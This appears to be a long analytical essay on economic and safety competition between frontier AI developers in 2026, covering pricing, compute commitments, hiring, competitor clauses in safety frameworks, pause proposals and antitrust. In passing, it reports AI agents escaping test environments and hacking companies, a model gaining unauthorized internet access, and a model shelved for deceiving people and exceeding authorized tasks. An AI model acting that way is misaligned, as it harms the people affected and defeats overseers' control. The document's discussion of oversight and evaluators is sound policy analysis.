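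Anthropic took a hard line with customers who had used up the tokens they had bought at a discount, though it could have protected its share by giving larger discounts. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* says this created an opening for OpenAI, which was more flexible. A company that badly wanted to stay ahead would have been reluctant to do that. On the other hand, Anthropic had struggled with outages and a shortage of computing in the spring, and a company has little reason to offer discounts to win customers it can't serve.

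### What the price war cost

Anthropic said in its filing that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. The company was still profitable before stock pay and charitable charges, with a margin of 15%, down from 19%.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which excludes stock pay, grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Stock pay was another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted costs, calculated by adding revenue to the adjusted loss, rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, or by about $1.24 for every extra dollar of revenue.

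OpenAI's costs include research and the training of future models, which it might have paid for anyway, so it did not necessarily lose 24 cents on each new dollar of sales. To find out whether it gave up profit on a sale, we would need to know the cost of serving that customer and estimate how long the customer would stay. OpenAI has not published either figure by model.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told *Fortune* that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. That can happen even when neither company cares about out-earning the other. In the two-company market, each profit-seeking company made 4 units and earned 16, although each would have earned 18 if both had made 3.

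The discounts OpenAI offers to customers of different rivals would be more revealing. Suppose it is bidding for two customers of the same size that cost the same to serve and are equally likely to stay. One buys from Anthropic and the other from a small developer that poses no threat to OpenAI. If OpenAI wanted only the customers' business, it would offer both the same discount. A larger discount for Anthropic's customer would suggest that OpenAI also valued Anthropic's loss. The reason could still be only that a weaker Anthropic would compete less effectively later, so the comparison would not rule out an induced concern for rank.

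### Spending ahead of revenue

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term agreements, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

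These amounts are small beside what Anthropic has agreed to spend. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts its computing and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of this by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over four quarters, slightly less than the payments due in the first year.

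Anthropic may not have to pay the full total. About $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions that the parties must meet before the arrangements take effect (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). For example, partners may first have to raise money, finish construction or get regulators' approval.

Parekh puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion. The closest comparable figures for Google and Meta are their capital spending, which includes data centres and chips that they will own. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $91 billion in 2025 and in February forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 and in January forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. Both companies also use this equipment for advertising, search and other products, and the profits from those businesses help pay for it.

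Several company leaders have said they worry more about spending too little than too much. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, Sundar Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, and that Google could find other uses for any surplus. On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta ran a greater risk by building too slowly. Sam Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would hurt it more.

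Dario Amodei has been more cautious. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he said that a developer that bought enough computing power for the growth it expected could go bankrupt if that growth came a year late. But Anthropic later signed some of the industry's largest computing commitments, though its revenue had also grown far more than most people expected.

### Why large orders fit either motive

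A company can believe that underspending is worse than overspending without caring about its rivals. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 and brings in $3 if customers need it. If the company buys a unit that nobody needs, it loses $1. If it fails to buy one that customers do need, it misses a profit of $2. The company should keep buying until the chance that customers will need the next unit falls to one in three, which means buying some units that will probably sit idle.

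If customers the company can't serve go to a rival and stay there, the company loses another $1 in later profit, which gives it an induced concern for rank. Serving those customers is then worth $4, so the company should keep buying until the chance of needing another unit falls to one in four.

Finally, suppose those customers would come back, but the company dislikes its rival earning the $2 of profit and gives that profit a rival weight of −0.5. Serving the customers is again worth $4 to the company, with $3 from revenue and $1 from keeping the profit from the rival.

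| What the company cares about | Value of serving the customer | Keeps buying until the chance of needing the next unit falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Present profit | $3 | 1 in 3 |
| Present profit and customers lost for good | $4 | 1 in 4 |
| Present profit and keeping profit from a rival | $4 | 1 in 4 |

The last two companies would place the same orders and, if demand fell short, report the same losses, so we cannot tell which kind a company is from the size of an order or a loss in one quarter.

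A company's use of spare computing capacity would be better evidence of its motives. If it left a data centre idle when it could rent it to a developer that posed no threat, it would be giving up income needlessly. If it rented to that developer but refused a close rival the same terms, it would be worried about the rival's progress, though perhaps only because that progress could reduce its own later profit. If it outbid a rival for chips it had no plan to use, it would be trying to keep them from the rival.

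Anthropic doesn't seem to have bought its expensive short-term computing for this purpose. It had been short of computing in the spring, and its sales grew 47% in the quarter when it bought the extra capacity. The long-term commitments are harder to judge, because most of the demand they are meant to serve does not exist yet.

### The race to the stock market

The companies need investors to pay for all this, which gives them another reason to watch each other. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to sell shares to the public first. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), each saw an early listing as a chance to shape how investors value both companies and to make its own chief executive the leading voice of AI. Executives at both also pressed the banks advising them for information about the other's plans. Some banks working for both had to separate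 their teams to prevent leaks.

Wanting to be the leading voice of AI sounds like a desire for rank, but a company that wanted only profit could also have reason to hurry its listing. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* explains that analysts thought investors might not have enough appetite for two such large share sales at once. In that case, the first company to list would raise money more easily.

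OpenAI had told some investors that it was aiming to list in September. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June and listed in November, while OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Listing first was evidently not OpenAI's overriding priority, although it may also have been unable to get ready sooner. It had not run out of money while it waited. Its last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and investors valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion in the week after its listing.

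### Bidding for researchers

Hiring is closer to zero-sum than sales. A company can find new customers without taking them from a rival, but few people have trained a frontier model, and others need years to learn. If Meta hires an experienced researcher from OpenAI, OpenAI has one fewer. Even in the short run this isn't quite zero-sum, since the researcher may achieve more at a company with more computing power. In the longer run, high pay draws more people into the field.

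This scarcity can push pay above the value of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher would add $30 million to the profit of whichever of two companies employs her and take $20 million from the other. Company A will pay up to $50 million to hire her from company B, because it would gain $30 million and avoid losing $20 million. B will pay up to the same amount to keep her. If the bidding reaches that limit, the winner pays $50 million for work worth $30 million, and both companies end up $20 million worse off than if she had never entered the field.

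Company A would pay a researcher up to $50 million if it cared only about its own profit. If it also had a rival weight of −0.5, meaning it valued each dollar B lost at 50 cents, and B currently paid her $10 million, A would pay up to $70 million, because losing her would cost B a net $40 million. An offer of $60 million would therefore show that A cared about its position relative to B, but only to someone who knew all of these figures, and newspaper readers would know only the size of the offer.

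Pay offers have been very large since mid-2025, when Meta began recruiting for a new laboratory. Sam Altman said on the *Uncapped* podcast that June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large, and told CNBC that Altman had neglected to mention his own counter-offers.

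| Researcher | Where they were working | Reported offer from Meta | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke | A start-up he helped found | About $250 million over four years, up from about $125 million (New York Times) | Joined |
| Ruoming Pang | Apple | More than $200 million (Bloomberg) | Joined |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years (Wall Street Journal) | Declined, then joined in October 2025 |

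Meta called the report about Tulloch's offer inaccurate. All of these sums depend partly on share prices and on how long the person stays.

None of the three came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies Meta most needed to catch. If Meta had mainly wanted to deny researchers to its strongest rivals, we would expect its largest offers to go to their staff. The three recruits' backgrounds therefore make it more likely that Meta was paying for the researchers' work. But reporters learned of only some of the offers, and Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI at the same time, for sums that may have been just as large.

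Google has more clearly paid to keep people away from rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year after leaving, while Google kept paying them. Google gets no work from them during that time, but it protects its methods until they are out of date, so the payments make sense for a company that wants only profit. Profit would be a weaker explanation if Google also paid people to stay idle who knew nothing useful to a competitor.

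Even a rejected offer can hurt a rival by forcing it to pay its own staff more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this kind of strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). After Meta's offers, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff the company was reconsidering their pay, according to *Wired*. In August 2025 The Verge reported special bonuses for about 1,000 OpenAI employees, some of them worth millions of dollars. If each had received $1 million, OpenAI would have spent about $1 billion, while Meta would have paid nothing to anyone who turned it down. The strategy is risky for the company making the offers, because it would have to pay any researcher who accepted.

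By contrast, Amodei said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in July 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked out their name. He thought matching the offers would damage the company more than losing some people would. A company anxious to deny Meta any gain would have found those losses harder to accept, though Anthropic may also have expected most of its staff to stay without a raise.

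Companies would often prefer not to bid for one another's staff. In 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Apple, Google, Intel and other technology companies of agreeing not to recruit each other's employees. They settled that case, and in 2015 four of them agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. By agreeing not to recruit, each company gave up the chance to hire its rivals' best people in return for lower costs for all of them. Companies that mainly wanted to outrank one another would have had little reason to make such agreements.

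### Amodei's "race to the top"

Competition for researchers can also affect how carefully companies work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to use this competition to spread safety practices. Many recruits say they chose Anthropic because of something responsible it did, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the same practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

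Amodei calls this a race to the top, meaning that companies compete to attract people who care about safety and so have to match one another's precautions. He doesn't mean that a careful company should try to build powerful AI before a careless one does.

An induced concern for rank would then promote safety. Suppose company B loses five recruits a year to company A because A has a safety practice that B lacks, and each recruit is worth $20 million to B. If the practice costs $50 million a year, B should adopt it even if its leaders have no interest in safety.

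Amodei's request to recruits is also evidence about Anthropic's motives. If other companies copy its practices, Anthropic loses an advantage in hiring, so a company that cared only about staying ahead would keep quiet about why people chose it. But Anthropic might also gain if rivals took on precautions that burdened them more than they burdened Anthropic, so the request doesn't prove that it puts safety before its competitive position.

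The effect may be weaker than Amodei believes. His evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't say which companies adopted which practices. A rival that becomes "interested" after losing a recruit may already have been planning the change or been under pressure from customers or governments. Amodei's explanation would be more convincing if dates showed that companies that lost recruits over a practice adopted it sooner than similar companies that hadn't lost recruits.

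Cost is another problem, because competition for staff should spread cheap precautions more easily than expensive ones, and slowing down is one of the most expensive. In the example, B would adopt any practice that cost less than $100 million a year, which is what the lost recruits are worth, but it would not delay a model for six months if the delay cost $2 billion. Recruits also have to know about a practice before it can influence them, which favours public commitments over careful work that outsiders never see.

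Anthropic's hiring could make other companies less careful. If the people who care most about safety leave OpenAI or Google for Anthropic, their old employers lose the staff most likely to object to risky decisions. The overall effect depends on whether these people influence their old employers more by leaving than they did while working there.

The most serious difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that a leading company speeds up the whole field, even though it also has more power to raise other companies' standards. He writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. Mowshowitz, however, reads Anthropic's filing as playing down how much the company would give up for safety.

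Anthropic seems to have sped up the field before it had a product on sale. Reuters reports that in late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter said Altman immediately told staff to rush out a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

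## Safety promises that depend on rivals, and the 2026 calls to slow down together

OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of what it thought Anthropic was about to do. Several developers have since written safety policies that let them relax their precautions if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

### Competitor clauses

These clauses appear in safety frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they will test for dangerous capabilities and guard against them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organizations that had published a framework by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they consider competitors' models when judging the risk from their own.

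They do this through marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk.

The conditions differ between companies. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the table uses the wording that Williams and colleagues collected, and for Google it uses the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

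| Developer | What a competitor has to do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Reach a dangerous level of capability, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards, if it can confirm the facts, sees no meaningful rise in overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor |
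| Google, April 2026 | Offer a similarly capable public model with few safeguards | Treat the risk added by releasing its own model as probably low |

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the highest danger level for hacking.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose three developers all have safeguards at level 10, and one drops to 4. If the other two only had to match it, they could also drop to 4, but under OpenAI's rule they would have to stop at 5. A single careless company can still cause that large fall, much as the most reckless player determines the danger for everyone in Polborn's race model.

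Meta's framework of February 2025 would count a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that its own failure made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

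### Concern for rank or a belief that lone restraint is futile?

A company might want such a clause because it thinks that strict safeguards are useless when a competitor has none, or because they put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI gave only the first reason. None of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage, though safeguards take time and money.

The two reasons would lead a company to relax different safeguards. If it believes that holding back alone is futile, it should give up only the safeguards that no longer reduce the total risk. If it is worried about its competitive position, it will want to give up any expensive safeguard that its competitor lacks.

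Many safeguards reduce the total risk whatever competitors do. A model that gives dangerous health advice harms more people if more people use it. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Safeguards against weapons misuse can help even when a competitor's are weaker, because a criminal may not know which company's model has the weakest safeguards, or may get further by using two models together.

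Google's policy partly follows this logic. When Google decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers the safeguards on competitors' models. It does not list those safeguards among the considerations for releasing a model that could automate AI research, where the main danger is losing control. This difference fits a belief about futility better than a concern for rank, although Google may take competitors' security into account for both kinds of model. OpenAI's clause also covers AI that improves itself, but the clause's condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from relaxing safeguards that still help.

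The clauses leave a lot to the judgement of companies that have a stake in the outcome. A developer seldom knows all of a competitor's safeguards and may be unsure how capable its own model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter protection. A company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate a competitor's model or underestimate the competitor's safeguards. It might then relax its own safeguards for competitive reasons while sincerely believing they had become pointless.

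### Anthropic gives up its unilateral promise

Anthropic's original 2023 policy went further than any of these clauses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that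 this situation had not yet arisen.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as Anthropic going back on its commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. The timing strengthens this criticism, because competitors could rely on the old promise only if Anthropic would keep it once it became a burden, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. Its later promises are less credible as a result.

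Those later promises depend on where competitors stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
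| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is roughly level with a careless competitor. That situation may be the most dangerous, and it is likely when the leading companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

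Anthropic has promised to use up a wide lead on safety, which a company that enjoyed having such a lead would be unlikely to do. But it has not promised to fall behind. In this it resembles Grieco's defensive positionalists, who mainly fear that others will overtake them. Anthropic might fear this because it would lose profit or influence over safety, or simply out of pride, and its policy is consistent with all three motives.

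### The calls of 2026

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under Anthropic's conditions, as Felstead (2026) sets them out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped.

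The idea gained support after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

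Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in early September for the industry to slow down. At a staff meeting, Altman then raised the possibility of a voluntary joint pause.

On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that:

1. Each company give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
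2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported slowing down.

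These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies would do, since a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

On 29 September leading developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. In December the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines requires a company to develop AI more slowly.

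Agreeing on a pace has been harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman told staff in October about three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree.

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

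Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the OpenAI essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI had not yet named a threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, so the essay did not commit the company to stopping at any particular point.

### What the companies gave up

Actions that cost a company money or time are better evidence of its motives, provided that it had no other good reason for them.

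| Action in 2026 | Possible cost | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August, and its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | Lost time | It had just had security failures |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Weeks without a new top model | A deceptive model could drive customers away |
| OpenAI postponed its stock market listing | Money and publicity | It could raise money privately and may not have been ready |
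| Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company | Exposure of secrets | Customers and regulators may trust it more |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Part of its lead | It could use the computers and staff for other work |

OpenAI's pauses came after incidents that would have worried any profit-seeking company. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the September pause came after another model gained limited access to the internet. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI says the September pause did real harm to its competitive position. But a company that kept training after such failures would risk lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers.

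The pauses may also have cost less than they seem to. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If a pause costs a company $300 million in later profit, but the idle training computers can earn $200 million by serving customers, the net cost is $100 million.

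OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence about its motives. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days before the Reuters report, in the middle of the price war, but OpenAI waited until November and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. This is evidence that OpenAI did not care above all about being ahead, since a company that did would have been tempted to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. But a company protecting its long-run profit might have waited too.

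OpenAI linked its postponed listing to its continuing safety work, but a company can stay private without training its models any more slowly.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of restraint without an emergency. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead.

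*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment. That makes it less likely that the delay was only a scheduling problem with a flattering explanation. But outsiders cannot yet tell how much later the finished model will arrive, because a better training method developed during the wait could recover some of the lost time.

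Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun. Promising it in advance might have persuaded OpenAI or Google to slow down too, as such a promise can in the race models, but a delay already under way gives them a chance to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

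### Who gains when everyone slows down

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) charges that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the rule. Suppose company A's capability is at 10 and company B's is at 8, and each normally gains 1 a month. After six months they would stand as follows:

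| Rule | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Both stop for three months | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Both go at half speed | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Neither may go above 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Only A stops for three months | 13 | 14 | −1 |

An equal pause or a common speed limit keeps A ahead, so Amodei's remark about commercial advantage is true for a leader but less true for a follower that expected to overtake. Followers in AI have often caught up within a year or two, so B could reasonably see an equal pause as a loss. B would do better under a ceiling, which stops A first and lets B catch up.

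Some of the proposals fit this pattern. Amodei, whose company leads in revenue, has called for limits on the rate of progress, and OpenAI has called for limits on the level of capability. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. At the time, only OpenAI had released a model as powerful as GPT-4. Musk signed the letter the same month he registered his own AI company.

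These three cases are weak evidence, because there is also a safety argument for each rule. A ceiling keeps everyone below a dangerous level, while a speed limit gives safety researchers more time without anyone having to decide where the danger begins. It is also unclear who would reach a ceiling first, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are now about equally capable.

Other evidence counts against the charge. If slowing down helped only the leader, companies further behind should have objected, but Musk supported it even though SpaceX trails the three leaders. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would call for a joint slowdown and keep going at full speed until the others agreed. Anthropic did that from June to November, but its six-week delay went further.

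Even a self-serving proposal may reduce the danger. Karpf thinks all three of Amodei's steps could be good ideas, and mainly objects to letting the industry design its own regulation.

### What information can settle

John Mearsheimer, a realist, argued that institutions have little influence on states, partly because states worry about relative gains. Keohane and Martin replied that institutions can show each side what the other gains and make one possible agreement stand out.

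Embedded evaluators could provide some of that information. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR has also worked inside Anthropic, so it could tell each company whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how either trains its models.

But a company may still hide the details its competitors would need to judge its lead, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Competitors would then have to trust the evaluator's conclusion, and Karpf doubts that they should. Evaluators who earn much less than the company staff they work beside may hope for a job there, and banks accept resident supervisors only because governments require them. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help with the problem of job offers, but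 they don't let an evaluator stay if OpenAI wants it to leave.

Developers have found it easier to test one another's models for faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's other access to Claude that August, it said it would still allow such tests. This fits better with developers caring about rank because of their situation than with their wanting it for its own sake.

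Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a warning can help everyone without changing who is ahead. The agreement therefore doesn't show whether companies would share information that could weaken their competitive position.

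Better information can stop A and B from bluffing about their positions, but it would not settle which rule to adopt. Even if both knew exactly how far ahead A was, A would still prefer an equal pause and B would still prefer a ceiling.

Pachocki has proposed a rule that could stand out in the way Keohane and Martin described. Developers would agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and would not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But developers calculate it per token and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

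*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its error per token. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120 units. If OpenAI's model divides the passage into 130 tokens, its error is 0.92 per token. If Anthropic's divides it into 180, its error is 0.67. If developers had to stop training once error fell to 0.70 per token, Anthropic would have to stop and OpenAI could continue, although neither model was better.

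Measuring the error per word would remove that difference, but developers would still be tempted to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They prefer other ways of slowing down but think a limit on perplexity would be better than none.

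### Antitrust law

Even if the developers agreed on a rule, American law might forbid them to adopt it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way.

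Such agreements are legally suspect for good reason. In the two-company market, both companies earned more by cutting output together, at their customers' expense. An agreement to release fewer AI models could have the same effect, whatever the companies said about safety.

Safety may not be an acceptable defence either. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, given the scale of the danger, but companies can't count on it. A company that lost could have to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

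The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a safety test, its developer and others with similar models stop work until they have dealt with the danger.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
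| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers agree directly with one another | High, because a court may condemn the agreement outright |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help a pause last by reassuring each company that the others will stop. They also make the pause legally dangerous, because they help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

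Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which is true of any work it does alone. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into how competitors may work together, and Felstead suggests the agencies use it to explain when a safety pause would be lawful.

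Companies could coordinate to some extent without an agreement, and American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as illegal in itself. If Anthropic publishes a promise to match its competitors' precautions, and OpenAI independently adopts a similar policy, each has a reason to be careful as long as the other is. This would resemble Fellner's quasi-agreements between sellers, but it would be fragile because the companies could not safely negotiate the details or punish a breach together.

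A law requiring every developer to stop at certain thresholds would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Congress has not passed one, but the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for legislation, even if it restricts competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore jointly ask Congress for a slowdown that they could not safely agree on among themselves.
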